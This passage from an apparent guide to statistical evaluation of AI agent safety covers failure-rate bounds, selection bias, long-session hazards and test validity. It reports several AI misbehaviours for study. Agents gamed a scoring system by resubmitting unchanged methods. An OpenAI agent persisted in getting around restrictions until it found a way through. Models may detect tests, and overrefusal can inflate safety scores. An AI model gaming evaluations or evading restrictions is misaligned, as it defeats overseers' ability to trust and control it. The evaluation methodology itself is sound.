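Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested whether language models give better help when they receive a description of the user's state, such as how focused the user is. When the description came with a policy on how to respond, 6 of 72 cases failed a basic safety check, compared with 1 of 72 in the comparison condition. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.116), but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the failure rate to a rise of 15.7, which is consistent with both no effect and a very harmful one. The team, which works for the company that developed the description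 format, flagged the imbalance for follow-up when it could have reported only that safety showed no significant change.

To claim that a change did no harm, a developer has to decide in advance how large a rise in the failure rate would be tolerable, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval for that rise is below this limit. This is called a *non-inferiority test*, and it usually takes far more than 40 cases. If both versions fail 5% of the time and the developer would tolerate a rise of 5 percentage points, an unpaired test with 80% power and a one-sided 95% confidence limit needs about 235 cases per version.

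Many teams build such checks into a *release gate*, an automatic rule that blocks a new version if its results are significantly worse. A gate is informative only if the team knows what it would miss. Ren and Ahn (2026) measured this in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* for a business-analysis agent that their team operates, using logs of 8,537 turns by 1,136 real users and seven measures of quality.

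They first split the users at random into two halves, 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference a test flagged was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits. With seven independent measures, that would happen only about 28% of the time, so most of the excess comes from the correlation between turns by the same user. A test that treated users as clusters, with thresholds set on half of the splits, raised false alarms in 4.5% of the remaining splits.

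Ren and Ahn then damaged the logs of one half on purpose, for example by blanking answers, and recorded the smallest rise in each measure that the gate detected 80% of the time. For failed deliveries, it was 3.2 points. The agent normally fails on 3.6% of turns, so the gate would miss a near doubling of the failure rate about one time in five. The smallest detectable rise was 18.1 points for users having to repeat a request and 35.5 points for repeats after a failed turn. Ren and Ahn conclude that at current traffic the gate detects only large regressions. They haven't yet used it on a real release, and real faults may be harder to detect than blank answers.

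### Why extra runs help a comparison more

Extra runs of the same cases do little to make the estimate of a single failure rate more precise, but they can help much more when comparing two versions. A case that is hard for both versions affects both scores equally, so its effect cancels out of the difference. The remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs and from differences in how much the change affects each case.

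In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta measured the noise from differences between questions and the noise from luck in the runs, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Luck usually contributed more. On MATH-500, the standard error due to differences between questions was typically less than half of that due to luck. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a comparison with one answer per problem and no pairing needs a gap of about 11 points for significance. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

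The two findings are consistent. Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score, describes how success rates differ between questions. That distribution implies ρ = 0.5, so half of the variance of a single score comes from differences between questions, and three runs per question reduce the total variance by only a third. If each question is equally hard for both versions, that half cancels out when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. The remaining variance comes from random variation between runs, and three runs per question reduce it by two thirds.

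Comparing two versions on the same cases cancels less of the variance between cases when a fix works than when the versions are similar, because the fix changes some cases more than others. In the example where the change halves every case's failure probability, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points with one run of each version per case, 4.6 with three, and 2.4 with unlimited runs. If a fix removes every failure, no variance cancels, because the new version's failure rate is zero on every case. The difference then equals the old failure rate, and extra runs reduce its standard error no more than they would for a single rate.

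Wang studied only tests of whether answers are correct and didn't correct for related questions. The balance also depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, luck mattered more than differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. A developer with a safety suite should measure both before relying on the pattern.

The McNemar test needs one verdict per case from each version, so it can't be applied directly when each version is run three times. The developer can instead take the difference in failures for each case and use the randomisation test described above, reversing signs case by case for a claim about these 40 cases, or for each family together for a wider claim. If the developer counts a case as failed when any run fails, both versions need the same number of runs, because extra runs give a version more chances to fail.

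### Cases chosen because they failed

A suite has more power if the old version often fails on it, so developers like to collect failing cases. But selecting cases this way can make a useless change look like a fix. Suppose a developer has 200 cases, each of which fails 20% of the time, runs them all once and keeps the 40 or so that fail. On the next run, about eight of those 40 will fail even if nothing has changed. The McNemar test gives a p-value below one in a billion for this drop from 40 failures to eight. The test is invalid here because every selected case had already failed, so none could get worse.

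Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The effect is weaker when the same cases tend to fail on every run, and it vanishes when each case either always fails or never does. If the 200 cases have the same average failure rate but ρ is 0.5, a case that failed once fails again 60% of the time, so about 24 of the 40 fail on the rerun.

The remedy is to run the old version again on the selected cases and use only the new runs as the baseline. This requires 40 more runs and access to the old version, which a model provider may have withdrawn. The test also has much less apparent power, since the baseline now has eight failures instead of 40. In the running example, the developer ran the old version on all 40 cases and kept every case whatever the result, so the ten failures are a fair baseline.

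Incident reports are an extreme form of this selection. A user may have worked with the agent for months and reported only the session that went wrong, so the old version might well pass if the developer replays that session. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) found this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a study of his own files, which AI agents edited daily under a shared set of rules. He recorded 118 failures over about six weeks and replayed five. For each, he made one copy of the files from just before the fix and a second that added only the fix, then ran the original task three times in each copy with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

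The agent completed four of the five tasks, but in three of those the failure never occurred, with or without the fix. A developer who had replayed only the fixed version would have credited three fixes with successes they didn't cause. The original incidents involved other models, so the newer model may no longer have the faults, or the replays may have lacked some detail that triggered them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi can't separate these explanations and notes that three runs can't show that a failure is gone. Two of the three replays also never tested the fix. In one, the fix was a guard against a destructive command that the agent never tried to run.

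In the remaining fault, an agent added a file without updating the counts in the documentation. This happened in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.10. The fix was a program that blocks any change with a wrong count. The logs are better evidence than the p-value that it worked, because they show the program rejecting the agent's first attempt and the agent then correcting the counts. A mechanical check whose effect is visible in every run needs little statistical support for the kind of error it covers.

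Written rules are harder to judge. On the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent greatly overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs without a rule against this, and in two of three with it. The exact 95% interval for two failures in three runs is 9% to 99%, so these results don't establish Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's claim that the rule made no difference. It could have helped a great deal or made things worse. All 30 replays with Sonnet 5.5 took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in computing.

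### The best of several fixes

Developers usually try more than one change. Suppose they try ten, all useless, and every case still has a 20% chance of failing. A run of 40 cases gives eight failures on average, but the lowest of the ten counts averages 4.3, so the best-scoring change appears to have a failure rate of about 11%. With ρ = 0.5, the same cases tend to fail each time, so the counts differ less between changes and the lowest apparent failure rate is about 13%.

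Running the winner again on the same cases corrects this bias and takes 40 more runs, after 400 for the search. The new result is a fair estimate for those cases. It can still be too high for other cases, because the developer may have picked the change that happened to suit these 40. Testing for that requires new cases. Alternatively, the developer can keep the original runs and require stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of changes gives 0.5% for each of ten, so at least nine cases would have to flip, with none flipping the other way.

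Automated research makes the problem larger because software can try far more changes than a person can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents tried roughly 150 training methods per behaviour, and the team warns that the best score among so many is "biased upwards". If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would on average be more than two and a half standard errors above the true value. This bias matters when comparing the agents' best methods with the 30 ideas the team collected from 28 human researchers, who couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score.

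Some of the agents exploited the same effect. The team's monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

### Fixes that fit only the test cases

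A change can also pass the suite by fixing only the cases in it. For example, the developer might add an instruction never to run the clean-up command from one of the incidents. All five cases in that family may then pass on every rerun, even though the agent could still remove the same files with another command. Training a model on the cases carries the same risk.

The remedy is to hold some cases back from development. These should be whole families, because a fix for one case will often fix others in the same family. Holding families back loosens the bound that a small suite can give. With four families for development and four held back, a clean result on the held-back families gives an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate if the families are the independent units, compared with 31% for a clean result on all eight. Held-back cases become development cases once the developer sees a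 failure among them and changes the agent in response.

Tests on agent harnesses suggest that a fix can raise scores on the tasks used to tune it without helping on new ones. A *harness* is everything around the model, including its instructions, tools and automatic checks, and several systems now let an agent rewrite its own harness to raise its score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for development, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Scores had improved when the tuning and the test used the same tasks. On the 34 unseen tasks, the four reported changes were +1.2, 0.0, −1.4 and 0.0 points. One task is worth 2.9 points, so a test this small could miss a modest gain, but the results show no sign of the earlier improvement.

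*Bad Genius* (2026) points out that held-back tasks from the same benchmark may not be enough. A harness can exploit a regularity in how the whole benchmark presents its tasks, and this shortcut works just as well on the held-back tasks. The paper's remedy is to keep those tasks but present them differently. In the running example, all 40 cases might use the same folder layout, and an agent could behave carefully only when it sees that layout. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further by also testing on five benchmarks that played no part in the initial tuning. Each of these steps requires building or adapting more tests, and even then the developer won't know whether the fix holds in long sessions if every case is short.

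### Separate tests for developing and judging

Chen and colleagues separated these roles more carefully than most. For each behaviour, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. A further benchmark, whose existence was hidden from the agents, measured the same behaviour in a different setting. The last test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model generates scenarios to provoke the behaviour and a judge model scores the conversation.

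For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest development score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Ten improvements out of ten give a p-value of 0.002 in the sign test. The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri, which left Petri as the only independent test. In those tests, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

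The benefit depended on using several development benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on resistance to hidden instructions with one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9%. In a larger trial on harmful requests, three teams each used a different benchmark, and there was also almost no average gain on unseen ones.

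Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking for two behaviours, and higher development scores made little difference above the median. On hidden instructions, Petri's harm score fell from 7.8 for a method near the bottom to 2.5 for the median method, but only to 2.1 for the best. On deception, the median method scored 5.4 and the best 5.7, a difference well within the error. Selection for luck or a limit on how safe such small models can become would produce this pattern, and four methods per behaviour are too few to distinguish these explanations.

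In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main results because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts.

A mitigation can also score well by making a model less useful. In the trial on harmful requests, one team worked with HarmBench, a set of such requests. Methods that the researchers rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%. An agent that refuses to delete anything would likewise pass all 40 of the developer's cases, so the suite also needs cases where the agent should delete a file.

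Chen and colleagues used three standard benchmarks to check for lost abilities. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a method can drop by up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, all ten reported methods scored lower than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The team acknowledges that passing rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

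Together, the ten drops look like a real loss. The sign test would again give a p-value of 0.002 if they were independent, but they come from only five underlying models, and five drops out of five give 0.06. Because every model answered the same 200 prompts, a paired test would have been more sensitive than comparing two intervals. Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference has about the same variance as a single score, so with 200 prompts any drop of more than about 7 points would be significant in a paired test.

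## From short cases to long contexts

Suppose each of the 40 cases is a five-turn conversation, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. A real programming session may last a hundred turns. The suite has no data past turn five, so any claim about turn 100 depends on an assumption about how risk changes with length.

### The hazard per turn

The *hazard* at turn t, written h_t, is the probability that the first failure happens at that turn, given that none has happened before. A session of L turns is free of failures only if every turn is, so the probability of at least one failure is

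1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_L).

If the hazard h is the same at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in L turns is 1 − (1 − h)^L. With a hazard of 0.1% per turn, that chance is 0.5% over five turns and 9.5% over 100.

Forty clean cases of five turns make 200 clean turns. With n = 200, the exact formula for a clean result gives an upper bound of 1.5% per turn on a constant hazard. At that hazard, the agent would delete the wrong file in 78% of 100-turn sessions, so the developer's clean result does not rule out an agent that fails in most long sessions.

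The developer could have spent the same 200 turns on two sessions of 100 turns. Two clean sessions also give an upper bound of 78% on the chance of failure in 100 turns, and this bound doesn't require a constant hazard. The 40 short cases cover many more situations, but applying their results to 100-turn sessions requires extrapolation.

The extrapolation treats the 200 turns as independent trials with the same hazard. If the eight families are the independent units, the suite has only 40 independent clean turns. The bound on the hazard is then 7.2%, and the chance of failure in 100 turns could be above 99.9%. Differences between sessions have the opposite effect, making the extrapolation overstate the risk of long sessions. If 7% of sessions fail on the first turn and the rest never fail, a session of 100 turns is no riskier than one of five.

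Short cases are most misleading about long sessions when the hazard rises with length, because they can't reveal the rise. An agent with no hazard for 20 turns and a hazard of 2% per turn after that would pass every five-turn case, however many times the developer ran it, but would fail in 80% of 100-turn sessions.

### Predicting a clean run from a clean test

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what to expect of a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that the failure rate is constant and that the test conditions match those in use. If a gamma distribution with parameters a and b describes the tester's prior belief about the rate, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

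[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

A tester with no prior knowledge can set a = 1 and b = 0, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. After a program has run for time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, this tester would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

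The formula works equally well with turns instead of hours. After 200 clean turns, the probability of failure in a new session compares with the upper bound as follows:

| Turns in the new session | Upper bound, constant hazard | Littlewood and Strigini's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 26% | 9% |
| 50 | 53% | 20% |
| 100 | 78% | 33% |
| 200 | 95% | 50% |

The last column is lower because it averages over all the hazards that the clean result leaves possible, while the bound uses the highest plausible one. That average also depends on the prior. With a = ½, the equivalent of the Jeffreys prior, the chance of failure in 100 turns is 18% instead of 33%. The tester with a = 1 needs 1,900 clean turns before the predicted chance of completing 100 turns without failure reaches 95%.

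Strong prior evidence could reduce the amount of testing needed, but it is hard to get. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours almost fully before the test begins. They also considered the record of a development method. If the method has succeeded n times out of n and the tester starts with no other knowledge, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five fixes all held up in long sessions could therefore give the next fix of the same kind a 6/7 chance, or 86%.

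### The same task spread over more turns

The best way to test the constant-hazard assumption is to keep the task the same and change the number of turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this with 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including writing Python functions and database queries, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents. The team split each instruction into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

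For comparison, each model also received the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. Fifteen models attempted every task ten times in each of the three conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the details arrived over several turns, losing an average of 39% of its original score. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 94.7% to 62.9% on commands for software tools. With the bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. On pass/fail tasks, models even had an advantage in the longer conversations, because they could answer at every turn and passed as soon as one answer was right.

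The team split each of 31 tasks into between two and eight shards and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did markedly worse with two turns than with one, but adding more turns, up to eight, made little difference. If each turn carried a constant 10% risk of failure, the pass rate would be 90% after one turn, 81% after two and 43% after eight. The results look more like a single penalty for having to start work before all the details are known.

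Five-turn cases can catch such a failure, as long as the user in them reveals the task bit by bit. However, eight turns are far from a hundred, and newer models have replaced all 15 that the team tested, so the size of the loss may be out of date.

The results also affect how many runs a long case needs. For each task, Laban and colleagues measured the gap between a model's 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores over the ten runs. Splitting the instruction more than doubled this gap, to about 50 percentage points on average, but lowered the 90th-percentile score by only 16%. Models could often still do the task but did it less consistently. More of the variance lies within cases, so ρ (the correlation between runs of one case) is probably lower than for single-turn cases, and repeated runs are more useful.

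Setting the temperature to zero reduced the gap much less when the instruction was split across messages than when it came in a single message. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the full instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with the split one. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap didn't shrink at all in split conversations.

### OpenAI on safety in long sessions

Laban and colleagues graded answers for correctness, and a model could lose track of a task without doing anything unsafe. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention being at risk, then many messages later give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

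OpenAI can see far more long conversations than outside researchers, and it had little reason to exaggerate the weakness. But it gave no failure rates or conversation lengths, so its statement supports a rising hazard but can't be used to estimate it.

Two months later, OpenAI announced an improved model in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to The Decoder, the company said the model was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations go well from start to finish, one in 20 contains a failure. If 95% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

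The second account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes an agent that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods and first released to a limited group of its own staff. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and in one case found one after about an hour.

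A model that keeps trying makes more attempts, so its total risk rises even if the risk per attempt stays the same. A test that ends after a few minutes would record this model as stopping at the restriction, as its predecessors did.

OpenAI also found that a series of steps can be unacceptable even though each step looks harmless alone. A grader that judges one turn at a time will miss such failures, so the estimated hazard will be too low at every turn. The grader has to review the whole session up to the turn being graded, which becomes harder as sessions get longer.

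OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gave no counts and noted that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. It recommends that future tests match real use in session length as well as content.

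Turning each failure into a test and a fix makes a system more reliable, but each gain takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from debugging a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The estimate rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

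### What might make the hazard rise

The simplest explanation is that the model loses track of early instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. When it trained a model specifically to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI published no figures.

Laban and colleagues tested a related remedy by having the user repeat earlier details. In one version, the user repeated all of them at every turn. In the other, the user repeated them once, in a final message. The average scores over four kinds of task were:

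| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One shard per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One shard per turn, all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repetition helped, so distance from the instruction is probably part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. In the last row, the final message to the model contains every detail, as the single message in the first row does. The main difference is that a conversation precedes it. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that conversation and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though it gave them extra chances to answer.

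A likely reason is that models build on their own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and rely too much on that first attempt. Later answers become longer as models patch the old one instead of starting again. The two reasoning models in the experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which leaves more room for assumptions. In the file-deleting example, an agent that has run one careless clean-up command may treat it as the normal way to clean up.

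Summaries are another possible cause. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around an agent may replace older parts of a long session with a summary. If the summary omits the user's request to leave a folder alone, the agent can't follow it. The shard experiment had no summarising step, so it provides no evidence on this. Summaries can also help. OpenAI reports that notes on safety-relevant context improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in over 4,000 checks, so some contained mistakes.

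A model may also give in because the user keeps insisting. The shard experiment didn't test this, since its simulated user only supplied information, and OpenAI's 2025 statement doesn't separate the effect of pressure from that of length. An experiment could separate them by comparing conversations of equal length, with and without a user who keeps pressing for the forbidden answer.

Each of these causes needs a different kind of long case to test it. Lengthening sessions with unrelated text tests whether the agent remembers an old instruction, but not whether it repeats its own mistakes or gives in to a persistent user.

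### Why long cases are scarce

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, has one of the best-known collections of long tasks (METR, 2026). It estimates an agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the number of turns or the amount of text. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

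In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of these would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. If an agent took no unwanted action in any of the 31 long tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate in such tasks would be 9.2%, even if the tasks were independent.

More runs of the same tasks wouldn't add much information. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task, ρ, was about 0.67, and six runs of a task gave only as much information as 1.4 separate tasks.

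The shortage of long tasks widened the error bars as models improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to determine the upper end of the interval. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The choice of statistical method also mattered more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

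METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The counts above apply to the earlier suite. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer who wants a model to write a hundred realistic long cases should therefore check them carefully.

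### Testing and reporting by length

A claim about long sessions needs enough long cases to reflect their share of the risk. Suppose 90% of real sessions last five turns, 10% last 100 turns, and the hazard is 0.1% at every turn. The long sessions would account for 68% of all sessions with a failure, but a developer who samples sessions in proportion to their frequency would have only four long ones among 40 cases. It is better to oversample long sessions and then weight the results to match the distribution of session lengths in usage logs. The same logs can supply the mix of users and topics.

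The developer should record the turn of the first failure in each run. The estimated hazard at turn t is then

(first failures at turn t) / (sessions that reached turn t without a failure).

Sessions that end early still count for the turns they completed, but this is fair only if the reason for ending is unrelated to the risk. If users give up when an agent starts to behave oddly, the sessions that continue will make the agent look safer than it is.

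Suppose the developer rebuilds the suite with 24 cases of five turns, 10 of 30 turns and 6 of 100 turns, and the agent passes them all. If the cases are independent, the results give these bounds:

| Turns | Sessions observed | 95% upper bound on failure in this stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 6 to 30 | 16 | 17.1% |
| 31 to 100 | 6 | 39.3% |

The six longest sessions also give an upper bound of 39.3% on the chance of a failure anywhere in a 100-turn session. This is about half the 78% from the original suite, and it holds whether the hazard rises, falls or stays the same during the session. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 clean sessions, or 5,900 turns.

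In suites with some failures, the measured hazard can fall with length even if no session becomes safer. Suppose a tenth of sessions have a hazard of 20% per turn and the rest have a hazard of 0.1%. The overall hazard is 2.1% at the first turn but only 0.13% at the twentieth, because nearly all the risky sessions have already failed. To test whether length itself raises the risk, the developer can put the same dangerous request at turn 5 in one version of a case and at turn 100 in another, then compare the two with the paired test from the last section.

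The developer can save compute by loading the first 99 turns of an old session from a saved transcript and running only turn 100. Repeated runs then take almost as little compute as those of a short case. These runs measure the hazard at turn 100 for that particular history. But if an earlier version of the agent produced the transcript, the new version might never have reached the same point, and its own mistakes won't be in the history.

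A language model can also play the user, as in the shard experiment, and can do so for hundreds of turns. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or the grading software in fewer than 5%. But their conversations were short, and the simulated user always revealed everything the model needed. Littlewood and Strigini, returning to their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the grader are right, rather than whether there are enough tests. A developer who runs thousands of simulated turns should spend part of the budget on having people read some of the long sessions to the end.

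## From a suite to open-ended use

Suppose the developer wants to tell users that the agent rarely deletes their files. Getting from the 40 clean cases to that claim takes an argument with three premises:

1. The failure rate on cases like those in the suite is below some bound, such as 7.2%.
2. The cases represent the situations that arise in use.
3. The agent behaves in use as it does under test.

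If all three premises are true, the failure rate in use is also below the bound. The interval methods in the earlier sections support only the first.

### The mix of situations in use

The 7.2% bound gives every case the same weight, but some situations arise far more often than others. Suppose 90% of real use resembles one family of five cases, and the other seven families share the remaining 10%. Five clean cases in the common family, even if independent, only bound its failure rate at 45%. If the agent fails at that rate there and never fails elsewhere, its failure rate in use is 41%, and a clean result on all 40 cases doesn't rule this out.

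*Reweighting* corrects for the mix. It multiplies the failure rate in each family by that family's share of use and adds up the results:

failure rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈.

With equal weights, the old version's failure rate is 25%. The estimate falls to 2.9% if 90% of use resembles one of the four families in which that version never failed, and rises to 91% if 90% resembles the family in which every case failed.

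Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. If the weights add up to one, the effective number of cases is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five of the 40 cases carry 90% of the weight, the 40 cases count as about six.

To find the weights, the developer has to sample real sessions at random and assign each to a family. A new product has no real sessions yet, and privacy rules may prevent the developer from reading those that exist. Some sessions will also match no family, and reweighting can't account for them. If 20% of sessions match no family, the failure rate could be as high as 26% (0.8 × 7.2% + 0.2 × 100%). This assumes that every unmatched session fails, which is hardly plausible, but the developer needs new cases or their own judgement to support a lower figure.

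The incident reports give a rough idea of how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a standard way to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, which is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the eight incidents are all of different kinds, the estimate is 8/8, or 100%, so there is no evidence that the list is nearly complete. If they fall into three kinds, only one of which occurred once, the estimate is 1/8, or 12.5%. With only eight incidents, either figure is very uncertain.

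The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts incidents into kinds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for naming failures found in records of agent sessions. The name must describe the behaviour without mentioning the repository, file or task, so that it can fit the same failure in another session. Each reported failure needs a word-for-word quotation from the record.

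### Whether the suite measures the right thing

Even a representative suite can measure the wrong property. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The developer wants to know whether the agent destroys users' work. A grader that only checks whether each file still exists would pass an agent that emptied the files.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks, warns that weak links between test tasks and the property they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy. It offers benchmark designers a checklist for strengthening those links.

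Psychologists have long checked construct validity by comparing tests. Two tests of the same property should rank people similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different properties should not agree too closely (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity failed in the trial by Chen and colleagues described earlier, where the agents' best method improved resistance to hidden instructions on one benchmark but reduced it on a related one.

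Another check is to change the test items slightly, for example by rewording them, and see whether the scores still make sense. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, warn that details of the software behind such a check can produce its conclusion without being visible in the reported numbers. They audited their own work on five safety benchmarks and two open models, and none of the results met their six conditions for a confirmed finding. The study shows that validity checks can go wrong, but it is too small to estimate how often.

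### When hard cases overstate the risk

The suite may exaggerate the danger in real use, because its cases were written to provoke the fault and most real sessions are routine. Suppose only one session in 20 involves cleaning up files. A 7.2% bound for those sessions then becomes 0.36% for all sessions, provided that real clean-up sessions are, on average, no riskier than the suite's cases and that no other session can lead to a deletion.

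It is hard to tell how risky a case is by reading it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated how likely small open models were to answer each version harmfully. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude, though the meaning hardly did. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

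An author who thinks a case is hard may have chosen one of its safer wordings. The developer can check whether the suite is harder than real use by running the old version on both the suite and a random sample of real sessions. If it fails more often on the suite, the suite's cases are harder, at least for the faults that version had.

### Models that recognise a test

The third premise fails if the agent can tell that it is being tested and acts differently because of it. A nearly empty repository or an obviously invented file name might reveal the test. The research is mixed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites both *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) and a 2026 paper by Knecht and colleagues whose title says that this awareness "has limited effect on behaviour".

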